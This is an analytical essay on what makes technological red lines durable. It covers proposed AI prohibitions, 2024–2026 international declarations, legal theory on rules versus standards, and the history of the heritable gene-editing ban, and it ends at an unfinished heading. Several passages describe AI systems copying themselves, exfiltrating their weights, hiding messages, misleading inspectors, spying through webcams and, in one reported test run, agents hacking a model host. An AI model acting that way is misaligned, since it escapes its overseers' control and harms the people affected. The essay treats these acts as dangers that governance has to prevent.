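# What makes a technological bright line durable, and which AI red lines could hold

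## What an AI red line is and what it means for one to hold

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that developers, users or AI systems must not cross, whatever the benefit of crossing it. Proposed lines cover AI control of nuclear launches, AI help with biological weapons and AI systems that escape human control. In 2025, the World Economic Forum published *AI red lines*, by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and eight colleagues. It includes this line: "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves."

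Suppose that by 2036 an ordinary office assistant program handles a big job by starting forty copies of itself on rented computers and closing them when the job is done, under a permission its owner gave once, years earlier. This may or may not count as autonomous copying. If customers like the feature and regulators allow it, the ban on autonomous copying could remain law with its wording unchanged but forbid almost nothing.

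A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to an input. The weights are stored as a file, which is very large for the strongest models, and anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run the model. Companies routinely copy the weights when they add servers. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, browse the web or send messages, look at the result and choose the next step with little human help. An agent with the right access can therefore copy a file itself instead of only explaining how, as a chatbot would. Autonomous self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without human help. Self-exfiltration means that it moves its own weights out of its developer's or operator's control without permission.

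A red line also differs from a bright line, which is a limit with an objective trigger that leaves little or no room for interpretation. A speed limit is a bright line but not a red one, because an ambulance may exceed it. The rule "AI must never treat anyone unjustly" would be red because it allows no exceptions, but "unjustly" is too open to interpretation for the rule to be bright. A limit on AI generally needs both qualities to last, and most proposals so far are better at ruling out exceptions than at defining a clear trigger.

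### Uses, behaviours, capabilities and development

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". A use is something people do with AI. For example, a state would cross a red line if it let an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A behaviour is something the system does, whether or not anyone asked for it. Russell and colleagues give the example of an agent that spies on people through webcams because the pictures would help it with a legitimate request. A law against misuse would not cover that harm, because the user has done nothing wrong.

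The difference between uses and behaviours affects how a regulator would act. Russell and colleagues expect governments to police uses mainly by punishing offenders afterwards, as with other limits on human conduct. For behaviours, they would add design requirements that apply before anyone releases the system, as aviation regulators do with aircraft.

Other proposals apply before any harmful act has happened. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to discuss unacceptable risks, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records the lines they discussed. One would ban the deployment of any model able to hide messages to other systems inside ordinary-looking output. This limits a capability, so deploying such a model would violate the line even if nobody had ever caught it hiding a message. Another would forbid companies to let a system update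 its own weights while running. This limits a development activity, and a company could violate it with a model that never harmed anybody.

The same label can cover two of these kinds of red line. The Forum's sentence on self-replication forbids an act, while the Global Call's example would forbid companies from developing or deploying systems "capable of" replicating without explicit human authorisation. A model that could copy itself but never has would comply with the first and violate the second. The kinds also require different evidence: a record of an incident for a forbidden act, a test for a forbidden capability, and usually access to the laboratory for a forbidden development activity.

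### Three tests for a lasting line

Russell and colleagues proposed three properties for an effective and enforceable red line. Clarity means that the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that a violation does severe harm and is something societies already clearly reject. Universality means that the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times. They also wanted compliance to be hard enough that engineers would have to change how they build systems, rather than just add a simple output filter.

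They then listed nine candidates, endorsed none of them, and conceded that several fall short. A ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation law has grey areas and varies between countries. The groups that discrimination law protects also vary by country. They do not discuss a weakness in a fourth candidate, the ban on physical attacks on humans. This ban may leave room for authorised military systems, and the pressure to cross that line will be greatest in armed forces.

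These properties help to decide which lines are worth adopting. Whether a line will last is a somewhat different matter, and three tests bear on it:

- **Clarity:** can people tell what is forbidden?
- **Verifiability:** can others tell whether someone did it?
- **Stability:** will the limit stay where its authors put it?

Clarity is also on the Forum's list. The list only partly covers verifiability, since a developer may be able to measure something that no outsider can see. Obvious unacceptability and universality are most useful as reasons to expect a line to last. If nearly everyone recoils from an act, few people will lobby for exceptions, and if the line applies everywhere, nobody can point to a rival who is exempt. But revulsion supports some lines more than others. Most people would be horrified by a machine that attacked a stranger, whereas a program that has copied itself to another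 server looks like any other program. The reason to forbid self-replication is what might follow, such as copies that nobody can shut down, so a ban will probably have to rely more on a clear definition and good detection than on disgust.

A red line can fail one of the tests and still do tolerably well on the others. A line against *power-seeking* by AI systems fails on clarity. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives two examples that might or might not count, a persuasive answer and a request for more computing power to finish a harmless task. Its authors think self-replication is easier to define because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. For the hard cases, they suggest setting one boundary for definitely acceptable behaviour and another for definitely unacceptable behaviour, then using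 case studies to shrink the grey area between them.

The demand for "meaningful human control" over weapons is hard to verify. A military can put an officer in front of every strike decision, but, as participants at the London meeting pointed out, an outsider can hardly tell whether the officer weighs the machine's recommendation or just approves it. For behavioural lines, the OECD.AI essay goes further and says developers should prove before release that their systems will not cross the line, much as nuclear operators must show that an accident is extremely unlikely. The essay concedes that developers of many current large language models probably cannot do this, but argues that the right level of safety depends on what humanity needs, not on what developers can manage. That principle is fair, but taken literally it would keep much of today's industry off the market, so the limit would face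 heavy pressure from the start.

Limits on computing power are weakest on stability. A rule that nobody may train a model with more than a stated number of operations is clear, and inspectors could check much of it from the records of large data centres. But as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models with the same computing power. Models under the limit therefore grow more dangerous, and someone has to keep lowering it.

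A line is durable if it is still in force, still understood in the same way and still mostly obeyed after the technology and the incentives have changed. A line can meet one of these conditions and fail another, as in the office assistant example, where the ban stays in force but gradually loses its meaning. "Mostly" allows for violations, since a law against theft can be durable even though some people steal. The condition about incentives is the demanding one, because a limit that nobody has yet had a reason to cross has barely been tested. A durable limit is not necessarily a wise one, since a bad rule can last for generations.

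### Why gene editing is a useful comparison

Hardly any limit on AI is old enough to have been through such changes, so the evidence has to come from other technologies. Gene editing is a close parallel. Somatic editing changes genes in a patient's body cells, such as the blood-forming cells of someone with sickle-cell disease, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable editing, also called germline editing, changes genes in sperm, eggs or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so descendants can inherit the change. Many countries permit somatic editing as medicine but forbid heritable editing.

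The same laboratory tools work for both, the possible medical benefits are real, and the tools have become much cheaper and better since lawmakers first drew the line. At least one scientist has openly crossed it, so we can see how a ban fares after a violation. AI red lines would need to withstand the same pressures.

The differences mostly make the AI case harder. Heritable editing needs a clinic, a willing patient and a pregnancy of about nine months, and it results in a child whose genes others can examine. An agent might copy a model in hours and leave only computer logs, which it may be able to alter. No large industry depends on heritable editing, whereas AI red lines would bind some of the world's most valuable companies, whose products governments regard as a source of national power. A capable AI system might also try to mislead inspectors. A weakness in the gene-editing ban is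 therefore a serious warning for AI, but the ban's success is weaker evidence that AI red lines could hold, because it may owe a good deal to the slowness of biology.

### From a scientists' statement to the Manchester Compact

Scientists brought the idea to governments. In Beijing in 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western researchers, produced a statement supporting several red lines, including one on systems that replicate or evolve without human oversight. Governments and companies took up a softer version at the Seoul AI summit the same year. Twenty technology organisations signed voluntary commitments to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and 27 countries and the European Union signed a similar ministerial statement. Because a company may pass such a threshold once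 it has added adequate safeguards, the threshold is a condition for going ahead rather than a red line.

The Global Call, launched on 22 September 2025 as the UN General Assembly met, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that would be actual prohibitions, with robust enforcement. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported that the first 200 or so signatories included ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and predicted that turning the words into action would be difficult. The organisers offered examples but endorsed no particular line, and left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. That made the call easy to sign, but it postponed the definitions, on which a line's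 survival largely depends.

The organisers suggested steps towards the deadline. States could endorse initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026, consult on definitions at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and open treaty negotiations by December. Participants at the London meeting were already less hopeful. They expected governments to avoid binding international limits for now, and broadly preferred to work through existing coalitions, purchasing rules and sector regulations.

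Political attention to AI red lines rose sharply in September 2026. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that host AI development to agree on what AI should never be allowed to do (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) links the warning to an incident that summer, when AI agents on an OpenAI test run hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

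On 21 September, the day of the panel's warning, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It listed 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, and remained open to others. They declared that AI must stay under human direction, oversight and control, and asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They did not name any act that should be forbidden. The closest they came was asking UN members to explore an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", so the consequence of crossing a threshold would be a meeting. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, with a more specific demand for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which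 AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human work.

Neither the United States nor China was on the list. The next day, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At the end of the month, after a White House meeting, AI companies signed an accord to police themselves. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes the accord as "morally binding".

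Nine national leaders and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, went into more detail on 9 November in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. They committed to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and to information sharing and early warning. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". A model that had copied itself to someone else's computers would be outside that control, so the promise does not cover what a ban on self-exfiltration is meant to prevent. Later in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

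The British proposal came on 30 November. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that nations must "draw a line in the sand". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. These are aims, and an inspector could not tell from them which acts are violations. Britain also intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises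 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

By early December 2026, with less than a month to the Global Call's deadline, governments had not reached the agreement it asked for. Some narrower limits exist. The American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance with AI, and the European Union's AI Act bans a list of practices. These all restrict what people may do with AI. The autumn's declarations cover what AI systems themselves may do, what abilities they may have and how companies may develop them, but they provide for evaluation, reporting and further talks rather than limits.

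## Choosing between a fixed rule and case-by-case judgment

To turn an aim such as "AI must stay under human control" into law, someone has to work out which acts it forbids. Legislators can do that in advance, or they can enact the general phrase and let a court or regulator decide case by case, after people have acted. Lawyers call the first kind of law a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, and the second a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed.

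A red line can be a fixed rule or a standard, which requires case-by-case judgment. "No company may release an AI system that poses an unreasonable danger to humanity" is a standard, even though it allows no exceptions. Legal scholars have compared rules and standards for decades, mostly with traffic, noise and accidents in mind. Much of their reasoning applies to AI, but their usual advice about rare events does not.

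### Who pays, and when

The best-known economic analysis of this choice is Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). It compares what fixed rules and case-by-case standards cost lawmakers, the people who have to obey the law and the officials who apply it.

A rule takes more work to write than a standard. To set a speed limit, legislators have to find out which speeds are dangerous, on which roads and in what weather, before the police stop anyone. If they instead require drivers to keep to a "reasonable" speed, they can leave that research to the courts.

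Drivers and companies then have to learn what the law requires of them. They or their lawyers can look up a rule, but under a standard they have to predict what an official will decide, which can take research. In *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, the legal scholar Russell Korobkin (2000) describes a manufacturer who wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the law allows dumping "where reasonable", the manufacturer may need to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the price of other sites. A standard that refers to normal practice in the trade takes much less research to follow, because the manufacturer only has to find out what competitors do.

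Finally, a judge or inspector has to apply the law. With a rule, they check whether a stated fact is present, while a standard also requires them to decide what the law required in that situation.

A fixed rule takes more work to draft than a law that leaves decisions to case-by-case judgment, but less work each time people consult or apply it. Legislators draft it only once, so a rule suits conduct that happens often and in much the same way. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out how it applies to something they are planning.

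### The break-even point

A simplified version of the argument fits in one formula. Let D be the cost of drafting a law and a the cost of each application, which includes the advice people buy beforehand as well as the work of inspectors and courts. After N applications, the law has cost D + N × a in total. The two forms cost the same when

N* = (D_rule − D_standard) / (a_standard − a_rule)

and beyond that number the rule is cheaper.

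Suppose a rule about AI agents costs $5 million to draft and $10,000 per application, while a standard costs $500,000 to draft and $100,000 per application. The rule costs $4.5 million more to draft but saves $90,000 per application, so it breaks even after 50 applications.

| Applications | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5.1 million | $1.5 million |
| 50 | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
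| 200 | $7.0 million | $20.5 million |

The rule also has to last long enough to reach that number of decisions. If companies make 20 relevant decisions a year, the break-even point comes after two and a half years, so a rule that is out of date after one year never reaches it. In Fon and Parisi's model of this trade-off (*Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, 2004), a law should be more specific the more often people apply it, and less specific the faster its subject changes. Both are increasing for AI, so the model gives no clear answer unless we know which effect is larger.

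Fon and Parisi also consider the effort of bargaining between political parties, which makes detailed rules harder to agree on. An international AI agreement requires bargaining between rival states, which may be one reason the declarations of autumn 2026 contain aims but no triggers. Another law professor, Eric Posner, suggests in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* that legislators may also choose standards for controversial subjects so that the courts take the blame for unpopular decisions.

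Posner also doubts that legislators could use Kaplow's model as a calculation. They would have to estimate the chance of an accident, the price of legal advice, the cost of trials and more. Legislators who had done enough research to find all those numbers would also know what the rule should say, so they might as well enact it. He observes that, in practice, legislatures mostly copy earlier laws. He does accept that such models can draw attention to things that matter even when nobody can measure them precisely. That is the formula's main use here, because it raises the question of what N should count.

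### Detail is a separate choice

Rules can be detailed, although people often object that they are crude. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed that content is, and the objection confuses the two. The 55 mph limit is a rule with very little detail. Legislators could add separate limits for rain, darkness and heavy lorries, and it would still be a rule, because drivers could look up the limits before setting off. A court applying "reasonable speed" could likewise consider only the type of road, or it could weigh twenty facts about the journey.

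A one-line rule differs in two ways from a standard under which a court weighs twenty facts. It is simpler, and its content is set in advance. If the rule fits badly, adding detail may be enough to fix it. For example, a flat ban on AI systems copying themselves would stop a hospital's scheduling program from restarting itself on a spare server after a power cut. Legislators could add an exception for servers on a public register, and the hospital could still check in advance whether its program complied.

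However, legislators can write exceptions only for situations they have thought of. Korobkin points out that even complex rules miss some facts that turn out to matter, and the problem is worse in a field where new kinds of systems appear every few months. A standard is easier to apply to unforeseen cases. Fon and Parisi note that people can keep applying the idea of reasonableness even as what is reasonable changes immensely. That flexibility makes a red line less durable, because the word "reasonable" can stay in a statute for a century while its meaning changes greatly.

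### Forbidding too much and forbidding too little

Korobkin illustrates the two errors of rules with everyday cases. If a town bans noise above 100 decibels after ten at night, a selfish neighbour can still play a stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from someone trying to sleep. The rule is under-inclusive because it misses conduct that it ought to stop. A safety law that requires every manufacturer of some product to fit a particular device is over-inclusive, because a manufacturer whose design makes the device redundant still has to pay for it.

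Standards go wrong too, when judges misjudge a case or people guess wrongly what a judge will say. Let e be the average cost of a law's mistakes per application. The break-even formula becomes

N* = (D_rule − D_standard) / ((a_standard + e_standard) − (a_rule + e_rule))

If the rule's mistakes cost $60,000 more per application than the standard's, the saving in the earlier example falls from $90,000 to $30,000 and the break-even point rises from 50 applications to 150. If they cost at least $90,000 more, the rule never breaks even.

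When harms are catastrophic, the harm from mistakes can easily outweigh all other costs. Suppose a clear rule lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 100,000 per decision because companies understand it in advance. That reduction is worth $100,000 per decision, more than the whole saving on lawyers and inspectors. A loophole that raised the chance by the same amount would more than cancel that saving. For a red line, the drafting budget therefore hardly matters, and legislators should mainly ask which form will lead to fewer disasters.

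Over-inclusion matters less when the forbidden acts have little value. Korobkin's example is a ban on leaving any rubbish in a park, which covers even harmless biodegradable scraps, but picnickers lose very little by taking them home. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without human help may also sacrifice little while few products depend on such copying. If customers come to rely on office assistants that copy themselves, the same ban will forbid something valuable, and companies will lobby for exceptions. Anyone drafting a red line should therefore estimate what the forbidden act could be worth in ten years, because that indicates how strongly people will oppose the line.

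### Rare disasters and frequent decisions

Kaplow's reasoning seems to favour standards for AI catastrophes because they are rare. Posner's summary of the model starts with the simplest case, in which nobody checks the law before acting. In that case, legislators compare the one-time cost of writing a rule with the cost of judging each accident, multiplied by the expected number of accidents. If they expect far fewer than one accident, they can skip the rule and judge any accident after it happens.

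Case-by-case judgment makes sense when courts and survivors can learn from the first accident. A standard gets its content from decided cases, and if the first case involves an AI system that nobody can shut down, a ruling that its release was unreasonable would come too late. The threat of damages does not solve this problem. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, point out that liability fails when the harm is so large that the firm responsible could not pay.

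The comparison should also count decisions rather than accidents. In another version of Posner's summary, people take legal advice before they act, so every consultation adds to the cost of a standard, whether or not an accident follows. A red line against uncontrolled AI has to guide each large training run, each model release and each grant of access to tools such as a payment account or rented servers. One developer might make dozens of these decisions a year, and the businesses that use its agents might make thousands. The number of decisions can pass 50 within weeks even when the expected number of catastrophes is close to zero.

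A defender of standards could reply that case-by-case judgment need not wait for harm. A regulator could examine each new AI system before its release and refuse the unreasonably dangerous ones, much as medicines regulators do with drugs. This is a good answer for releases, which are few and take months to prepare, so a few more weeks of study would be tolerable. But prior approval is impractical for an agent that may decide several times an hour whether to open an account or start another process, because taking even a day to review each request would halt its work. It also concentrates the pressure on a few officials, who must judge what is "reasonable" while a company waits and its rivals gain ground.

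### How people behave under each form

In the simplest economic models, people understand the law as well as the available information allows and then follow their interests. Korobkin asked what changes when they have ordinary human biases, such as the self-serving bias. In experiments he cites, people who read the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they had been assigned to play. Under a duty to drive reasonably, most drivers will therefore think they already do. An AI developer with a duty to install "adequate" safeguards is similarly tempted to think its safeguards are adequate, and also has a great deal of money at stake.

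Posner predicts the opposite, that people "will overcomply with standards". His main example, taken from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, is motorcycle helmets in the Soviet Union. Around 1960, the only helmets available came from the West, and the government ran a press campaign against people who wore them. It never banned helmets, but riders began to wear them only at night. Loyalty to the state was a standard with no fixed content, and people with a reputation for disloyalty could lose a job or an education, so people avoided anything that might look disloyal. Posner thinks courts in a free country can cause the same overcompliance on a smaller scale. He concludes that a standard may be the wrong choice even for rare conduct, because of all the harmless things people will stop doing.

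Which of them is right about AI companies probably depends on how much a company gives up by being cautious. Overcompliance is likely where a bad reputation is ruinous and caution is easy, as with the motorcyclists. A developer in a close race has a strong motive to judge its own safeguards adequate, and also a motive to look careful. The easiest way to satisfy both is to publish long safety reports and set up committees while keeping to the release date. An over-cautious industry would be acceptable for the sake of a red line against catastrophe, but displays of caution alone would not reduce the danger.

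A precise rule can lead well-meaning people to treat whatever it permits as acceptable. Many people want to be good neighbours and take their idea of good conduct from the law. A limit of 100 decibels gives them a clearer signal than a ban on "unreasonable" noise, and some will turn the music down without any threat of a fine. But Korobkin notes that considerate people may also conclude that 99 decibels is neighbourly. Similarly, a careful AI developer might treat anything just below a legal threshold as safe because the law permits it.

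Korobkin also discusses hindsight bias. People who know that an event happened overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand, so a court that judges reasonableness after an accident tends to be too harsh. The bias presumably also works the other way. A reckless release that happened to do no damage will look reasonable in retrospect, and the next company can cite it. With a rule, the inspector only has to establish whether the company did the forbidden thing, regardless of whether it caused damage.

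The last bias Korobkin discusses, the endowment effect, affects how easily legislators can tighten a rule later. People value something more when they already have it than when they only want it. Korobkin applies this to bargains between neighbours, but it probably holds for permissions as well. A rule that allows everything below a certain amount of computing power gives companies a clear entitlement, and they are likely to fight harder to keep it than they fought to get it.

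### When only the companies know what compliance costs

A regulator often has to set a requirement without knowing how much it will cost, while each company knows its own costs. Kotowski and colleagues modelled this problem with banks as the example. A precaution, such as holding more capital, benefits the public, but the regulator wants it only from banks that can take it cheaply. The regulator has to guess the costs if it sets a rule, but with a standard it can tell banks to take "due care", infer their costs from what they do, and then fix the requirement. Some banks, however, will guess wrongly what "due care" requires and have to pay again to change course.

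If there are many small banks, none of them can influence the outcome alone, and by watching them the regulator often learns enough to set a better requirement than it could have guessed. A single large bank knows that the regulator is watching and can exploit that. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a precaution is worth 0.75 to the public and costs a low-cost bank 0.1 if taken at the start. If adding it later costs an extra 0.7, the total is 0.8, which is more than the benefit, so a regulator who weighs costs against benefits will not require it. The bank foresees this and skips the precaution. A rule announced at the start avoids the problem, provided that the regulator would really enforce it.

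The AI industry resembles the single large bank more than the many small ones, because a few developers build the most capable models. Also, once thousands of businesses depend on a model, a regulator who finds its safeguards inadequate must either disrupt them all or accept the safeguards. Under a standard, "adequate" could easily come to mean whatever the largest developers had already done.

The model does not settle whether a rule or a standard is better, because it assumes that the regulator can enforce rules perfectly and knows how much good the precaution does, and neither is true of AI. Kotowski and colleagues also find that standards become more attractive as uncertainty about costs grows. This uncertainty is large for AI safeguards. For some cases, they suggest a hybrid in which a rule first removes the worst option and a standard governs the choice among the rest. For self-exfiltration,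 a fixed rule could forbid AI systems from moving their own weights to computers outside their developers' control, and a standard of reasonable security could cover how developers prevent it. The security standard could then change with the technology without changes to the ban.

### How rules loosen and standards harden

Korobkin describes rules and standards as the two ends of a spectrum and says a law can move along it in either direction without any change to its text. Neither a fixed rule nor a case-by-case standard is therefore sure to stay one.

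A rule becomes more like a standard when officials make exceptions that nobody could have predicted. If courts occasionally excuse a speeding driver who was taking a sick friend to hospital, the speed limit is still a rule, though a less pure one. If they excuse drivers often and for many reasons, nobody can tell in advance what the limit is, and the law has in effect become a duty to drive reasonably. Exceptions that legislators write down beforehand do not have this effect. They make the rule more complicated, but people can still look up the answer. For a red line, unwritten exceptions are also more dangerous because each one makes the next easier to grant.

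Some older rules in American competition law condemn certain agreements between competitors automatically, whatever their effects. *Rules Versus Standards in Antitrust Adjudication* (Crane, 2007) describes a "creeping transition" from such rules to judgments based on many factors, and links it to the field becoming less political and more technical. The same could happen to AI red lines, which will also be in the hands of experts. Someone who understands a system in detail can usually see why a particular breach did no harm. They may be right each time, but after enough breaches are excused, people can no longer tell from the rule what they may do.

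Standards can become rules through precedent. Schauer (2005) named this "rulification" in *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards*. Korobkin's example is a law that requires landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. One court finds that an apartment without heating fails the test. If later courts look at similar apartments afresh and happen to agree, the law is still a standard. If they hold that an unheated apartment is uninhabitable because the first court said so, the law now contains a rule about heating, though whether leaks or insects make an apartment uninhabitable may remain open to argument.

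Courts can also combine a fixed rule with case-by-case judgment. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, the court had to decide when a service provider may use a contract to escape liability for its own negligence. It refused to enforce such clauses where they offend public policy, and it listed six characteristics to look for. Lawyers can learn from the list which facts matter but not how much weight each has, so most cases remain uncertain.

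A broad AI standard would need a steady supply of similar cases to harden into a rule in the same way. Posner notes that courts tend to derive a rule when earlier decisions deal consistently with recurring facts, and to fall back on a standard when the decisions are few or contradictory. Catastrophes are too rare to provide precedents, so a standard that officials apply only after disasters would stay vague. Decisions on prior approval are more frequent and could produce a rule, but only if the regulator publishes its reasons and treats its earlier decisions as binding.

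### A procedure for choosing

The following steps put the considerations in a workable order:

1. Count the decisions that the limit has to guide, including routine ones by users and AI agents. The number of disasters it is meant to prevent is a poor substitute.
2. Ask whether anyone could repair the harm from the first violation. If not, officials have to settle what is forbidden before the act, through a rule or through prior approval.
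3. Look for a fact that outsiders can observe and that goes closely with the danger. If there is one, build a rule on it. If there is none, use prior approval for the few large decisions and publish the reasons.
4. Estimate the cost of both errors, including what the forbidden act may be worth in ten years. Write any necessary exceptions into the rule as specific facts.
5. Use standards for the safeguards around the line, where methods will change, and keep them out of the line itself.

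If legislators have chosen a rule where they needed a standard, people doing harmless things file more and more requests for exemptions, companies cluster just below the threshold, and inspectors begin to overlook breaches they consider technical. If they needed a rule but chose a standard, every company reports that it complies, competent lawyers give contradictory advice, and the regulator decides whether a product complies only after it is in use.

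It is easy to miss a standard inside a rule. A ban on AI systems copying themselves "without appropriate approval" forbids nothing definite until somebody decides who may approve copying, how specific the approval must be and how long it lasts. The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" in the Seoul commitments of 2024 has the same problem. "Explicit human approval" is narrower, but an inspector would still need a definition of it.

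## How the ban on heritable gene editing was drawn and enforced

Many countries banned heritable gene editing long before anyone had a practical way to do it. Up to 2015, nobody was known to have started a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, which makes the ban look successful, although nobody had yet tested it much.

### From improving the species to treating patients

In the 1960s, scientists who talked about changing human heredity were mostly thinking about the whole species. At a 1962 London symposium called *Man and His Future*, the geneticist Hermann Muller proposed that couples volunteer to have children with sperm from outstanding men. Theologians and other critics objected that scientists had no right to decide what future people should be like. Distinguishing somatic from heritable changes would not have settled that argument, because the scientists' purpose was to change later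 generations.

The line became useful in the 1970s, when researchers learned to cut and join DNA from different organisms and could imagine repairing a faulty gene in one sick patient. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume DNA experiments that researchers had paused the year before. They agreed on stricter laboratory containment for experiments they judged riskier. The meeting led to the arrangements that later upheld the line, although it did not draw the line itself because human genetic engineering was not on the agenda. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made containment rules a condition of its grants and used an expert committee to review experiments.

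The NIH soon had to use that power. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients with an inherited blood disease, in Italy and Israel, without his university's approval, and the NIH cut his funding. His experiment was somatic, but it showed that a researcher might go ahead as soon as a technique seemed usable.

A US presidential commission then examined the ethics in its 1982 report, *Splicing Life*, which likened somatic therapy to other medical treatments and found heritable changes much more troubling. In 1985 the NIH committee announced that it would consider somatic proposals but would not "at present" entertain germline ones. That year W. French Anderson, a leading gene therapy researcher, published three conditions for attempting heritable changes (Hildt, 2016, *Human Germline Interventions*). Doctors should first have substantial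 experience with somatic therapy, animal studies should show that heritable changes could be made safely and reliably, and an informed public should approve.

The divide suited researchers because giving up something they could not yet do made the work they wanted to do look like ordinary medicine. But the American version of the line included the words "at present" and a list of conditions, which made it a moratorium with reasons to reopen it later.

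### What each legal instrument forbids

European governments chose a stricter form, which would be called a red line in AI. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, allows people to modify a human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. Charo points out in *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* that this rules out heritable changes even to prevent a lethal disease. The treaty lets states restrict many of its protections for reasons such as public safety or health, but not Article 13.

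The word "aim" limits what the article covers. Chemotherapy can damage a patient's sperm or eggs and so alter the genes of later children, but the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997) says that such unwanted side effects do not violate the article. It also allows researchers to modify sperm and eggs in the laboratory, with an ethics body's approval, if nobody will use them to make a child. A separate article forbids creating embryos for research.

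The treaty has few means of enforcement. It leaves penalties to each state. The Council's Secretary General may ask a government to explain how its law complies, but the treaty provides for no inspectors. By the end of 2015, 29 states had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Britain, Germany and the United States never signed. When joining, a state may opt out of an article that conflicts with its existing law, and Croatia, Denmark and Norway did so to let children donate bone marrow to a parent. None of the three opted out of Article 13, and when they joined, nobody was waiting for heritable editing as families were for bone marrow transplants.

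European Union law adds a ban on gene therapy trials that modify a subject's "germ line genetic identity". Isasi (2021), in *Human Gene Editing*, notes that no official guidance explains the phrase. She also compares national laws, which forbid quite different acts:

- **Canada** makes it a crime knowingly to alter a human cell or embryo in a way that descendants could inherit, so a scientist could break the law without any pregnancy.
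- **The Netherlands** forbids starting a pregnancy with an embryo or reproductive cell whose germline someone has intentionally altered.
- **France** forbids altering genetic characteristics in order to modify a person's offspring, but exempts work to prevent and treat genetic diseases, without saying how far the exemption goes.
- **Israel** forbids creating a person from deliberately modified reproductive cells, but allows researchers to apply for a licence for certain genetic interventions.

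Countries that have legislated usually punish violations with prison sentences and fines. Isasi considers criminal law an exceptional tool in medical research, one that governments use to express the strongest possible condemnation.

The United States has no such criminal law. Its main barrier since the end of 2015 has been a paragraph in the annual budget. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reported the first version, a House bill that would have barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from spending money to evaluate such work. Testing a new drug or biological product on people requires an exemption from the FDA, and the trial may normally begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless it objects. If Congress had only told the FDA to ignore applications to edit embryos, trials could have started after 30 days. The wording in *119th Congress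 Public Law 37*, enacted in November 2025, prevents this. It bars the FDA from acknowledging an application for research that involves creating or modifying an embryo with a heritable genetic change, and it treats the application as never received.

The paragraph is neatly drafted, but it expires with the budget. A U.S. House bill for fiscal 2027 repeats it word for word. *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (Smith, 2026) reports that Congress approved stopgap funding until 11 December 2026, and stopgap laws usually carry over the previous year's conditions. If Congress ever dropped the paragraph, the FDA could review embryo editing like any other new treatment, weighing risks and benefits case by case. That would replace a fixed rule with a standard without any vote to permit the practice.

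### Counting the bans

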